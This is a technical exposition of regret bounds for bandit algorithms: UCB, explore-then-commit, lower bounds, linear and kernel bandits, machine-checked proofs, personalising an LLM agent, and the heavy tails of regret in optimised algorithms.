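The learner detects large gaps quickly, and very small gaps add little regret even if it never detects them. The worst gap is about 0.019, where the two columns cross at about 18,900. This gap shrinks roughly like 1/√T as the horizon T grows, so a learner can have logarithmic regret on each fixed problem and still have worst-case regret of order √T.

Actual regret is usually well below the bound. The proof allows for averages at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, but most averages are much closer to the true mean. With a gap of 0.1, a worse action whose average is close to its mean falls behind after roughly 930 plays instead of 3,962, so a typical run has a regret of about 840.

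Other learners can use the same good event. Slivkins analyses successive elimination, which plays all remaining actions in turn and permanently drops an action once its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound. On the good event it never drops a best action. As long as a worse action survives, its interval and that of a best action overlap after n plays each, so

Δ ≤ 4σ√(2L/n),

which allows up to 32σ²L/Δ² + 1 plays, about four times as many as UCB. The order of the regret is the same. In fact, Slivkins remarks that the rest of the proof depends only on the property that "an arm played many times cannot be too bad", so any learner with this property has both kinds of bound.

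### Exploring first and then committing

Explore-then-commit is the simplest learner that we can analyse in the same way. It is the Explore-first rule from earlier, which plays each action m times and then plays the one with the highest average for the rest of the run. Here the good event has to cover only K averages, one for each action at the end of exploration, so we can replace L by the smaller

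L′ = ln(2K/δ).

On this event, the action that the learner commits to has a gap of at most 2σ√(2L′/m), by the same comparison as before. If no gap exceeds 1, then

R_T ≤ Km + 2σT√(2L′/m).

The first term grows with m and the second shrinks. The sum is smallest at m = (σT√(2L′)/K)^(2/3), where it equals 3Km, or

3·K^(1/3)·(σT√(2L′))^(2/3).

In the example, L′ is 5.99 and m is about 3,106, so exploration takes 31,060 rounds and the bound is about 93,200. UCB's bound is 39,800. The difference grows with T because the first bound is of order T^(2/3) and UCB's is of order √T, up to the logarithm.

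A better analysis can't lower the exponent 2/3, because every fixed m does badly for some gap. With two actions, normal noise and a gap of 1, the learner loses m during exploration. If the gap is σ/√m, the worse action has the higher average after exploration with probability 0.24, and the learner then loses σ/√m in each remaining round. The first loss grows with m and the second is of order T/√m, so no choice of m keeps both below order T^(2/3).

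With nine gaps of 0.1, however, explore-then-commit has regret below UCB's bound. The same m of 3,106 is enough to identify the best action on the good event, so regret is 9 × 3,106 × 0.1, or about 2,800. UCB's bound is 3,570, though UCB loses only about 840 in a typical run. If the learner knew that the gap was 0.1, it would need only 1,199 plays of each action, and regret would be about 1,080. But it does not know the gap, so with gaps of 0.5 it still plays each action 3,106 times and loses about 14,000, while UCB loses at most 718. With gaps of 0.1 and a horizon of a billion, explore-then-commit with m chosen for that horizon loses about 280,000, and UCB at most 4,810.

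### What no learner can beat

Two lower bounds limit how much further improvement is possible. One concerns the worst problem for a given horizon and has a short proof.

Let the noise be normal with standard deviation σ, and start with a problem in which all K actions have the same mean. The average play counts add up to T, so some action a receives at most T/K plays on average. Now raise the mean of a by Δ and run the same learner again. The learner can notice the change only by playing a. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence a run provides for telling the two problems apart. Each play of a adds Δ²/(2σ²) to it, so the total is at most TΔ²/(2σ²K). By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two problems by at most the square root of half the divergence, which here is at most Δ√(T/K)/(2σ). The average number of plays of a therefore rises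 by at most T times this amount, and in all other rounds the learner loses Δ:

E[R_T] ≥ ΔT·(1 − 1/K − Δ√(T/K)/(2σ)).

The right side is largest at Δ = (1 − 1/K)·σ√(K/T), and there it equals

½·(1 − 1/K)²·σ√(KT).

With ten actions, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, every learner has an expected regret of at least 640 on some problem with a gap of only 0.0014.

This limit applies to high-probability bounds too. In this problem, regret can never exceed ΔT, about 1,420. To average 640, it must exceed 300 in at least 30% of runs, so a bound of 300 cannot hold with probability 95%. A high-probability guarantee for all gaps must therefore be at least of order √(KT), and UCB exceeds this order only by the factor √L. Because of the constants, the two bounds are further apart in the example, at 640 and 19,900. Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck removed the logarithm from the worst-case bound on expected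 regret with a variant of UCB called MOSS, which adds less to the averages of frequently played actions.

The other limit is the Lai–Robbins bound from earlier, which fixes the problem and lets T grow. For normal noise, it means that a learner whose expected regret grows slowly on every problem must in the long run play an action with gap Δ at least about 2σ²·ln T/Δ² times on average. Its expected regret is then at least about

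Σ 2σ²·ln T/Δ(a).

For a million rounds and nine gaps of 0.1, this is 622. The proved UCB bound has 8 in place of 2 and L in place of ln T, which makes it 5.7 times as large. UCB thus has the right dependence on T and the gaps, but its constant is too big.

A third limit concerns how much the learner's behaviour varies between runs. Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026), in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, define instability as the largest standard deviation of an action's final play count. Under a condition on the learner's regret, they prove that worst-case regret times instability is at least C·T^(3/2), where C does not depend on K or T. A learner with worst-case regret of order √(KT) must therefore have an instability of at least order T/√K, which is a sizeable share of all rounds when there are few actions. Two trials that follow the same rule on the same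 treatments may assign very different numbers of patients to each treatment, even if their regret is similar. They also give an algorithm whose tuning parameter trades regret against instability, and it comes within a factor of order log K of the lower bound.

### Regret that stops growing

The gap-dependent bound grows with T only because L contains ln T, and L contains ln T only because of the union bound over play counts. The mixture bound from the previous section avoids that union bound. With ρ = 1 and δ/K in place of δ, the half-width after n plays is

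w(n) = (σ/n)·√(2(n + 1)·ln(K√(n + 1)/δ)),

and with probability at least 1 − δ the intervals of all actions contain the true means in every round, for ever. The formula contains neither T nor the current round.

Let UCB use w(n) instead of σ√(2L/n). By the same chain of inequalities, the learner plays an action with gap Δ that it has already played n times only if Δ ≤ 2w(n). Since w(n) shrinks to zero, this inequality fails once n is large enough, and the learner never plays that action again. With ten actions, σ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.1 for each of the nine worse actions, the largest n that satisfies the inequality is 1,810. With probability at least 95%, the learner therefore plays each worse action at most 1,811 times, and its regret never exceeds 1,630, no matter how long it runs.

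This is the constant-regret learner mentioned earlier. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give the bound as order K·ln(1/δ)/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the best mean and the second best. The calculation above also produces ln K and, because of the √(n + 1), ln(1/Δ).

This is compatible with Lai and Robbins's theorem that expected regret must grow like ln T, because expected regret includes the runs in which the intervals fail. Suppose the best action has such a bad start that its upper bound falls below the mean of the second-best action. Its interval doesn't widen while the learner plays something else, so the learner may never return to it and may lose the gap in every later round. This happens in at most a fraction δ of runs, but δ is fixed, so those runs can add a term proportional to δ·T to expected regret. The Lai–Robbins theorem covers only learners whose expected regret grows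 slowly on every problem, so it doesn't apply to this one.

The bound depends on ln T again if we want low expected regret. Setting δ = 1/T keeps the contribution of the failed runs below 1, but it makes the intervals depend on T. The bound rises from 1,630 to about 3,650 for a million rounds and about 4,920 for a billion. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that this choice gives their learner an expected regret of order K·ln T/Δ, the same as ordinary UCB.

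The choice between the two therefore depends on whether the user can accept a bad run with probability δ. If δ is 5%, regret can stop growing in the other 95% of runs. But to keep the average regret over all runs small, the learner has to keep checking the other actions, which adds regret that grows with ln T.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

The three papers that overlooked the learner's dependence on its own data show how easy it is to make mistakes in this area. One safeguard is to write the proof in a language such as Lean, so that a program checks every step. Degenne and Rauber's *Bandit algorithms in Lean* does this for the expected regret of explore-then-commit and UCB. The project has since grown into a library called Lean Machine Learning.

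Most of the work is in the definitions. Lean Machine Learning's *Defining an Algorithm* represents a learner as a distribution for its first action plus, for each later round, a rule that turns the whole history into a distribution for the next action. The environment has the same form, with rewards in place of actions. Because the dependence on past data is part of the definition, a proof can't ignore it. The library also contains a proof that the learner and the environment together determine the distribution of everything that happens. So a result about play counts and averages that holds when the environment draws all rewards in advance also holds when it draws them one at a time, which justifies using the stack of rewards.

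The UCB theorem in the library is close to the one proved above, but it is a bound on expected regret. It assumes independent rewards from a fixed sub-Gaussian distribution for each action. The learner adds √(2cσ²·ln t/n) to each average, up to a small shift in t, where t is the current round and c is a tuning constant, so it does not need T. The theorem bounds expected regret by a sum over the actions whose main term is

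8cσ²·ln(T + 1)/Δ(a).

This term has the same form as 8σ²L/Δ, with c·ln(T + 1) in place of L, and for the same reason. For σ = 1/2 and c = 3, it is almost the (6/Δ)·ln T that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove for rewards between 0 and 1. A further term, proportional to the gap, depends on c and T. By a union bound over play counts, the probability that an action's mean lies above its interval in round t is at most t·t^(−c), and these probabilities have a finite sum over all rounds if c exceeds 2.

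The steps that need no probability have their own theorems. One, in the documentation of LeanBandits, the project's earlier form, starts from two conditions that the good event guarantees. If the best action's upper bound is at least its mean and the chosen action's lower bound is at most its mean, then the chosen action's gap is at most twice the half-width. A second theorem uses this to limit the number of plays. A version that holds with probability 1 − δ could reuse both theorems, but would need the good event in place of the calculation of expected values.

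In April 2026, the description of Lean Machine Learning listed three main results as "a first proof of concept": the framework for algorithms, the explore-then-commit bound and the UCB bound. It did not list a high-probability regret bound, a lower bound or the constant-regret theorem. The project's *Roadmap* for the first year includes more concentration inequalities, further bandit results, and a demonstration in which an AI system formalises a paper on bandits or online learning. Reinforcement learning, where actions change the state of the environment, is planned for the second year.

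A proof of this kind has also been checked in Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean. *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL* (Faber, 2025) verifies probabilistic guarantees and regret bounds for UCB.

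## The proof for rewards that are linear in known features

The regret bounds for a finite list of K actions grow with K, because the learner has to try each action separately. Suppose an advert has six elements, such as a headline, a picture and a colour, with ten options for each. That makes a million possible adverts, and a learner that treats them as unrelated needs a million rounds to show each one once. By the worst-case lower bound of the previous section, with σ = 0.5, for every such learner there is a problem on which its expected regret over those rounds is at least 250,000.

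But the adverts share options, and if each option adds a fixed amount to the expected reward, 60 numbers determine the mean rewards of all the adverts. Displaying one advert then gives information about the roughly 470,000 adverts that share at least one option with it.

### The linear model

A linear bandit describes each action by a list of d known numbers, its features. We can identify the action with this vector, so A_t now stands for the feature vector of the action chosen in round t. The reward is

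X_t = ⟨A_t, θ⋆⟩ + η_t,

where θ⋆ is a vector of d unknown numbers, the inner product ⟨a, θ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the noise η_t is conditionally sub-Gaussian with scale σ. For the adverts, d is 60, and each feature records whether the advert contains a particular option. The ordinary bandit problem is the special case in which action i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so that d = K and no action gives information about another.

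The set of available actions may be infinite and may change from round to round. The oracle knows θ⋆ and takes the best action available in each round. Regret is the sum over rounds of the difference in expected reward between the oracle's action and the learner's.

The algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues is called OFUL, short for "optimism in the face of uncertainty linear bandit algorithm". It works like UCB, but uses a confidence region for the whole vector θ⋆ instead of a separate interval for each action.

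### Estimating the parameter

After t rounds, OFUL estimates θ⋆ by ridge regression. It picks the vector θ that minimizes

Σ (X_s − ⟨A_s, θ⟩)² + ρ‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the rounds so far, ‖θ‖ is the length of θ and ρ > 0 is a constant. The second term keeps the solution unique even when the learner has tried only a few directions, but it pulls the estimate towards zero. The solution is

θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ · (A_1X_1 + … + A_tX_t), with V_t = ρI + A_1A_1ᵀ + … + A_tA_tᵀ.

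Here I is the identity matrix, and AAᵀ is the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of A. The matrix V_t replaces the play counts. In the ordinary bandit problem it is diagonal, and its entries are the numbers of plays plus ρ. In general, the quantity

w_t(a) = √(aᵀV_t⁻¹a)

measures how little the data reveal about action a, even if the learner has never played it. For an ordinary bandit action with n plays, it equals 1/√(n + ρ).

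### The self-normalised bound

The noise enters the estimate through the vector S_t = η_1A_1 + … + η_tA_t. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(S_tᵀV_t⁻¹S_t) ≤ σ√(2 ln(√(det V_t/ρ^d)/δ)) for all t at once,

where det is the determinant. The bound is called self-normalised because V_t, which sets the scale for measuring S_t, comes from the same data as S_t.

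The proof is the mixture argument from the scalar case with vectors in place of numbers. For each fixed vector λ,

M_t(λ) = exp(⟨λ, S_t⟩ − (σ²/2)·Σ ⟨λ, A_s⟩²)

is again a non-negative supermartingale. Averaging over λ with normal weights of variance 1/(σ²ρ) in each coordinate gives

M_t = √(ρ^d/det V_t) · exp(S_tᵀV_t⁻¹S_t/(2σ²)),

and Ville's inequality keeps this below 1/δ in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 1 and A_t = 1, the result is exactly the earlier scalar bound. The average covers every direction λ simultaneously, so the proof needs no union bound over actions and works for infinitely many of them.

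Bounding the error of θ̂_t now takes one line of algebra. From the formula for θ̂_t, V_t(θ̂_t − θ⋆) = S_t − ρθ⋆. If ‖θ⋆‖ is at most b, the term ρθ⋆ contributes at most √ρ·b, so on the good event

√((θ̂_t − θ⋆)ᵀV_t(θ̂_t − θ⋆)) ≤ β_t, where β_t = σ√(2 ln(√(det V_t/ρ^d)/δ)) + √ρ·b.

The vectors θ that satisfy this inequality in place of θ⋆ form an ellipsoid centered at θ̂_t. It is narrow in directions that the learner has tried often and wide in the others. For any action a, the predicted rewards ⟨a, θ⟩ within the ellipsoid range from ⟨a, θ̂_t⟩ − β_t·w_t(a) to ⟨a, θ̂_t⟩ + β_t·w_t(a).

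### The ellipsoid in two dimensions

In this example, d = 2, σ = 0.5, δ = 0.05, ρ = 1 and b = 1. The three available actions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. The table shows β_t·w_t(a), the largest possible error in each action's predicted reward.

| Data so far | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 100 plays of (1, 0) | 0.26 | 2.63 | 1.87 |
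| Another 25 plays of (0, 1) | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Another 100 plays of the diagonal | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

After the first 100 plays, the ellipsoid is a thin ellipse, about ten times as long in the untried direction as in the other. The error for (0, 1) has grown slightly, because β_t rises with the determinant while the plays give no new information about that direction. In the third row, the learner can predict the diagonal action's reward to within 0.45 without having played it. In the last row, playing the diagonal action reduces the error for (0, 1) from 0.56 to 0.38.

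### The optimistic choice and its regret

In each round, OFUL looks at all pairs of an available action a and a vector θ in the ellipsoid, and plays the action from the pair with the largest ⟨a, θ⟩. This is the same as playing the action with the highest upper bound,

⟨a, θ̂_(t−1)⟩ + β_(t−1)·w_(t−1)(a).

If the estimate after 125 rounds in the example is (0.6, 0.3), the upper bounds are 0.88 for (1, 0), 0.86 for (0, 1) and 1.08 for the diagonal, so OFUL plays the diagonal. If the estimate stays the same, OFUL keeps playing the diagonal for the next 100 rounds.

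By the same chain of inequalities as for UCB, on the good event the gap in round t is at most twice the possible error:

Δ_t ≤ 2β_(t−1)·w_(t−1)(A_t).

For a finite list, the next step was to add up 1/√n over the plays of each action. Here the learner may never play the same action twice, so we need another way to show that w_(t−1)(A_t) cannot stay large. The elliptical potential lemma provides it. Adding A_tA_tᵀ to V_(t−1) multiplies the determinant by a simple factor:

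det V_t = det V_(t−1) · (1 + w_(t−1)(A_t)²).

Each play in an uncertain direction thus makes the determinant noticeably larger. But the determinant cannot grow fast. If all feature vectors have length at most 1, the diagonal entries of V_T add up to at most ρd + T. The determinant is the product of the d eigenvalues, which have the same sum, so it is largest when they are all equal, and det V_T ≤ (ρ + T/d)^d. Taking logarithms and using min(1, x) ≤ 2 ln(1 + x) gives

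Σ min(1, w_(t−1)(A_t)²) ≤ 2d·ln(1 + T/(ρd)).

With two features, ρ = 1 and a million rounds, the right side is 52.5. By the same argument, w_(t−1)(A_t) can be 0.1 or more in at most 2,637 of those rounds. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace the idea back at least to work by Lai, Robbins and Ching Zong Wei in 1979.

It remains to pass from squares to the gaps themselves. The sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. If mean rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β_t is at least 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

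R_T ≤ 2β_T·√(2dT·ln(1 + T/(ρd))) for all T at once,

and β_T is at most σ√(2 ln(1/δ) + d·ln(1 + T/(ρd))) + √ρ·b. Both β_T and the final square root contain a factor √(d ln T), so regret is of order d√T·ln T. (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues state the bound with a somewhat larger constant.) The number of actions does not appear.

With the two-dimensional example's constants, the regret bound is about 55,600 after a million rounds, or 0.056 per round. For the million adverts, with the features scaled to length 1 and the same σ, δ, ρ and b, the bound is 0.90 per round after a million rounds and 0.13 after 100 million. After 100 million rounds, UCB's bound for a million unrelated actions is about 0.85 per round. The linear bound is worse than UCB's when the actions have no features in common, because with one feature per action it is of order K√T, up to logarithms, while the direct proof gave √(KT).

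As with a finite list, a gap improves the rate. If every suboptimal choice loses at least Δ, then Δ_t ≤ Δ_t²/Δ, and adding up the squares gives

R_T ≤ 8β_T²·d·ln(1 + T/(ρd))/Δ.

In the two-dimensional example with Δ = 0.1, this is about 30,900 after a million rounds, and it grows only as ln² T. A learner that can choose any point in a disc has no such gap, because some actions are always almost as good as the best.

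### What each assumption does

The learner has to know σ and b, because β_t contains both. The scale σ accounts for the noise, and b accounts for ridge regression shrinking its estimate towards zero. If either value is too small, the ellipsoid may exclude θ⋆ with probability greater than δ.

The proof uses the bound on the length of the feature vectors only to limit the determinant. OFUL can calculate det V_t from its own data, so it can run without this bound, but we need it to say in advance how fast regret grows. The limits on the mean rewards cap the loss in the few rounds where w_(t−1)(A_t) exceeds 1.

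The proof's most important assumption is linearity, which lets it use rewards from one action to learn about others. If the true means are not linear in the features, the ellipsoid may not contain a useful parameter vector. The available actions can change in any way between rounds, as long as the set for each round does not depend on that round's noise.

### Computation and the original experiment

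With a short list of available actions, the learner can calculate every upper bound and compare them. Flynn and colleagues note that finding the exact maximum over a continuous set is NP-hard in general, so they search for it approximately. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reduce the computation by repeating the optimistic choice of θ only when the determinant has grown by a constant factor. With a factor of 2, two features and ρ = 1, the learner repeats the choice at most 37 times in a million rounds, and the main term of the regret bound rises only by a factor of √2.

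The paper compares OFUL with ConfidenceBall, an earlier algorithm of the same type by Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade (2008). The actions and θ⋆ were in the two-dimensional unit disc, the noise was normal with σ = 0.1, and δ was 0.0001. Over ten repetitions, OFUL had much lower regret, which the paper describes as an order-of-magnitude improvement. A version of OFUL that rarely recomputes its choice had similar regret and used about 1/350 of the computation.

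The size of the confidence regions explains most of the difference. At round 1,000 with these settings, ConfidenceBall's radius formula gives 20.2, while β_t is at most 1.56 if ρ and b are 1. The experiment covers a single easy problem, and ten runs are too few to test a failure probability of one in 10,000. Still, the result agrees with the theory that smaller valid regions mean less exploration of actions the data have already ruled out.

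### Smaller regions, and regions that are not valid

Flynn and colleagues made the regions smaller again. In the simplest version of their method, β_t is the square root of the sum of the squares of its two parts, instead of their plain sum. After the first 100 plays in the two-dimensional example, this lowers the radius from 2.63 to 1.91. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) explains that the older proof gives a larger radius because it bounds the noise and the ridge term separately and then adds the two bounds, which the newer proof avoids doing.

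The worst-case regret is still of order d√T·ln T, but the practical gain can be substantial. Flynn and colleagues used the learners to tune a classifier on three datasets, with 500 rounds and 100 repetitions. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 81.8% over all rounds, against 76.4% for OFUL, and on the other two it was about 2 percentage points higher than OFUL's. The learners' best accuracies were nearly the same, so the gain came from spending fewer rounds on poor settings. The reward was only approximately linear in 20 randomly generated features, so the theorem did not strictly apply.

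No learner can do better than order d√T in the worst case, so only the logarithm in the rate can be improved. One factor of √(ln T) comes from β_T and the other from the elliptical potential lemma. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, remove one of these two factors, up to still smaller factors, when the set of actions is evenly curved, like a ball. LinUCB is another name for this kind of learner.

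They also show that on such sets the ellipsoid does not have to contain θ⋆. If we replace β_t by any fixed α > 0, regret is still sublinear with high probability, although the bound gets worse as α approaches zero. Curvature makes up for the missing optimism because, on a ball, a small change in the estimate always changes the best action a little, so the learner keeps collecting information about every direction. On a polygon, the best action is usually a corner, which stays the best when the estimate moves slightly. Ben Yahmed and colleagues construct a polygon on which, for every small enough α, regret is linear with constant probability. A valid confidence region is therefore sufficient for any set of actions but unnecessary for some.

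### Kernel models

Many reward functions are not linear in any short list of features, but kernel methods allow infinitely many features. A kernel is a function k(a, a′) that returns the inner product of two actions' feature vectors without computing the vectors. The estimate and the widths w_t(a) can be computed from these inner products alone. The assumption ‖θ⋆‖ ≤ b then limits how irregular the reward function can be.

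The bound above is useless when d = ∞, but the proof uses d only to bound ln(det V_T/ρ^d). Work on kernels instead uses the information gain γ_T, which is half the largest value of this quantity over all choices of T actions. β_T and the potential lemma each contribute a factor of √γ_T, so regret is of order γ_T·√T, up to logarithms.

*Efficient kernelized bandit algorithms via exploration distributions* (Hu, He and Sutherland, 2025) proves this rate for the expected regret of a family of learners that multiply the bonus by a random number in each round. UCB is the special case where the number is always 1. For the smooth squared exponential kernel, γ_T grows only like a power of ln T. For the rougher Matérn kernels on inputs with p coordinates, γ_T grows like T^(p/(2ν+p)), up to logarithms, where ν measures smoothness. With p = 2 and ν = 2.5, the regret bound is of order T^0.79, and when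 p is at least 2ν, the bound is no longer sublinear. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) proves a sublinear bound for Matérn kernels by letting ρ grow with the horizon.

The optimal rate is √(Tγ_T), which is T^0.64 in the same example. Ma and Scarlett (2026) prove in *A General … Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* that, for essentially any continuous kernel, no learner can beat this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. According to Hu and colleagues, some elimination methods achieve it. These methods use the earlier remedy of fixing each phase's plays in advance, but they often perform poorly in practice and need a lot of computation.

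Until recently, it was an open problem whether UCB could match them with better confidence intervals. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, construct a kernel and a way of choosing actions for which the factor √γ_T in the interval width is unavoidable. So no interval that works for every kernel can close the gap, although a narrower one might still exist for Matérn or squared exponential kernels.

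### Personalising a language model agent

*Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the linear recipe to adapt an AI agent to one user without changing the underlying model. In the main test, each of the 18 actions combines one of two ways of using memory, one of three ways of gathering information and one of three response styles. After each task, the learner receives one score for the whole combination. The features describe the individual choices and pairs of choices, so what the learner finds out about a user's dislike of long answers applies to every combination that produces them.

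The learner chooses actions by Thompson sampling. It draws a random θ from a normal distribution around the ridge estimate and plays the best permitted action for that θ. It does not use the ellipsoid to choose, but the proof still relies on the self-normalised bound to limit the estimate's error. With high probability, regret after n tasks is of order d^(3/2)·√n, up to logarithms, against an oracle that picks the best permitted action each time. Lee and Oh (2024) report in *Improved Regret of Linear Ensemble Sampling* that the extra factor of √d compared with OFUL is typical of randomised learners.

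On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the personalised agent scored 0.28 higher than the unmodified agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, at following a simulated user's preferred level of detail. It did not solve significantly more tasks. Most of the gain came from preferences the user stated at the start. Sharing information between combinations added only 0.022 over a learner that treated all 18 as unrelated. We would expect a small benefit here, since in a fixed context the choices and their pairs still leave 14 independent numbers to learn instead of 18. With at most 20 learning tasks per user, a regret bound of this order is also larger than the most the learner could lose, so the theorem does not explain the result.

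## How large regret is in the runs where the bound fails

The proofs in the last two sections bound regret only on the good event. The remaining runs make up at most a fraction δ of the total. Regret in those runs could be only slightly above the bound, but for the learners with the lowest expected regret it can be close to the largest possible loss. In this section the learner knows the noise distribution, which is normal with standard deviation σ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

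### Typical runs

The version of UCB that adds √(2 ln t/n) to the average of an action played n times before round t attains the Lai–Robbins lower bound on expected regret, including its constant. So does Thompson sampling with a separate normal draw around each action's average.

Fan and Glynn (2022), in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms*, prove two limit theorems that hold for both learners. With two actions and a gap of Δ, the first is a law of large numbers:

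R_T/ln T → 2/Δ with probability one.

The second result is a central limit theorem. For large T, regret is approximately normal with mean (2/Δ)·ln T and variance (8/Δ²)·ln T. With more than two actions, the mean and variance are each sums over the worse actions, because each worse action's play count eventually depends only on its own rewards.

With Thompson sampling, the logarithm arises because the learner waits longer each time before playing the worse action again. After j plays of that action, the chance of choosing it in the next round is about exp(−jΔ²/2), so the next wait is about exp(jΔ²/2) rounds. With Δ = 0.5, each wait is about 13% longer than the one before. The waits add up to T after roughly (2/Δ²)·ln T plays, each of which adds Δ to the regret.

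For a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, mean regret is 55 with a standard deviation of 21, so regret stays below about 90 in 95% of runs. The earlier theorem, for a slightly more cautious UCB, guarantees only that regret stays below 292 at δ = 0.05. The ratio of standard deviation to mean, √(2/ln T), is 38% here and falls so slowly that it would reach 10% only at a horizon of about 10^87 rounds.

These are limits for a fixed gap. In simulations with two actions and much less noise, *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) finds that UCB's expected regret matches the Lai–Robbins formula only when the gap is large.

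### The chance of losing x is about 1/x

A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 21 would make a regret of 1,000 practically impossible. But the central limit theorem describes the bulk of the runs, and the extremes behave differently. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study every algorithm that attains the Lai–Robbins bound on all problems of a given class. For normal rewards with known variance, they prove that

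P(R_T > x) ≈ 1/x

for all x between T^a and c·T, where a can be any number between 0 and 1 and c is a suitable constant. The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that tends to 1. A probability of 1/(50x) or 1/(x·ln x) would also qualify, so the theorem fixes the exponent of x but not the probability itself. It holds on every problem in the class, including the easy ones with large gaps.

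Expected regret is about (2/Δ)·ln T, so by Markov's inequality, regret exceeds x with probability at most (2/Δ)·ln T/x. The new part of the result is that the probability is not much smaller than this bound.

Typical regret and expected regret both grow like (2/Δ)·ln T, so the runs with very large regret contribute a share of the expectation that shrinks to zero as T grows, and you can't detect them from the average.

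### How a learner abandons the best action

Large regret begins with bad luck on the best action. Suppose that after m plays its average lies d below the rival's true mean, and that the learner has played the rival so often that the rival's upper bound is close to that mean. UCB returns to the best action only once √(2 ln t/m) exceeds d. If the learner is to stay away until round x, the misleading sample therefore has to contain about

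m = (2/d²)·ln x

plays. The average of those m rewards lies Δ + d below its own mean, which happens with probability of about exp(−m(Δ + d)²/2). Inserting m gives

x^(−((Δ + d)/d)²).

The exponent is −4 for d = Δ and −1.21 for d = 10Δ, and it approaches −1 as d grows. So when UCB hardly tries the best action for a long time, the most likely cause is that the action's first few rewards were very low.

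In the extreme case, a single low reward can cause large regret. With a gap of 0.5, UCB doesn't choose the best action again for 1,000 rounds if that action's first reward is 4.22 below its mean, which happens in about one run in 81,000. For a million rounds, the first reward has to be 5.76 below the mean, which happens in about one run in 233 million. The delay is a thousand times longer but only about 2,900 times less likely.

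Large regret could also arise because a rival looks too good, but this is far rarer, because the learner keeps playing the rival and so keeps correcting its estimate. With a gap of 0.5, the rival's average over 1,000 plays would have to be 0.5 too high for it to look as good as the best action, which has a probability below 10^(−54). Fan and Glynn prove in general that in runs with large regret, the averages of the worse actions are still close to their true means.

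The calculation above uses UCB's formula, but the proof covers every algorithm that attains the Lai–Robbins bound. Suppose the best action's mean is lowered until it lies d below the rival's. On this altered problem, such an algorithm plays the lowered action only about (2/d²)·ln T times and spends nearly all other rounds on the rival. As in the argument of Dann and colleagues, each play of the lowered action makes the same history less likely on the true problem by only a fixed factor, here about exp(−(Δ + d)²/2), so such histories have a probability of at least about T^(−((Δ + d)/d)²) on the true problem. In these runs, the algorithm behaves as it should on the altered problem and has too little data to distinguish the two problems.

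With more than two actions, the two best actions determine the tail of the regret distribution. The learner plays the third-best action more than x times only if both better actions look bad, which has probability about 1/x².

### Rewards with lighter tails

The exponent is the ratio of how surprising the misleading sample is under the best action's true mean to how surprising it would be if that action were only as good as the rival. The first quantity determines how often such a sample occurs, and UCB abandons the action when the second is large. With normal rewards, an extremely low sample is almost equally surprising in both cases, so the ratio approaches 1.

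Rewards of 0 and 1 cannot be absurdly low. Take means of 0.6 and 0.5, and KL-UCB, a version of UCB with confidence bounds fitted to such rewards. The worst possible start is a series of zeros. After m zeros, the upper bound in round t is 1 − t^(−1/m), which reaches 0.5 when t = 2^m. A lock-in of a million rounds therefore takes 20 zeros in a row, and the best action produces them with probability 0.4^20, about one in 91 million. In general, the probability of a lock-in until round x is

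x^(−ln(1 − 0.6)/ln(1 − 0.5)) = x^(−1.32).

Fan and Glynn prove that this is the exact exponent for KL-UCB. The tail is lighter than 1/x but still polynomial, and it approaches 1/x as the means move closer together. For means of 0.51 and 0.50 the exponent is −1.03.

A lower limit on rewards does not by itself make the tail lighter. For a standard family of continuous distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, the tail is again 1/x, because a few rewards extremely close to 0 are almost equally unlikely under either mean. The lighter tail requires the lowest possible reward to have positive probability. Normal rewards with unknown variance also give a 1/x tail, for a different reason. In these runs, the best action's first few rewards are low and nearly identical, so the learner estimates a tiny variance and treats the low average as accurate.

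These results mostly concern families in which the mean alone determines the whole distribution. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends them to much larger classes, such as all distributions on a known interval, or all distributions with a known bound on a moment higher than the mean. The paper's algorithm sets the upper bound for each action to the highest mean of any distribution in the class that is still compatible with the observed rewards. The algorithm attains the lowest possible expected regret to leading order, and the tail of its regret is no heavier than 1/x.

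The tail may be lighter on some problems in these larger classes. For example, if the best action always pays exactly 1 and the other action pays 0 or 1 at random, the best action cannot produce a misleading sample. When rewards can take only finitely many known values, Panda and Agrawal find the exact exponent, which is again a ratio of two degrees of surprise. For the larger classes, their upper bound does not always match the known lower bound, and they leave closing the gap to future work.

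### Variance and confidence

A 1/x tail that ends near T keeps expected regret logarithmic but makes higher moments much larger. Fan and Glynn prove that the average of R_T^p grows at least about as fast as T^(p−1) for every p > 1. The second moment therefore grows at least roughly as fast as T, although the variance in the central limit theorem is only of order ln T.

In the example with a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, the central limit theorem gives a variance of 442. In one run in 233 million, a terrible first reward keeps the learner away from the best action for the rest of the million rounds, and regret is about 500,000. These runs alone add about 1,070 to the variance. A simulation of 1,000 runs would almost certainly contain none of them, so its standard deviation would be near 21 and it would miss most of the variance.

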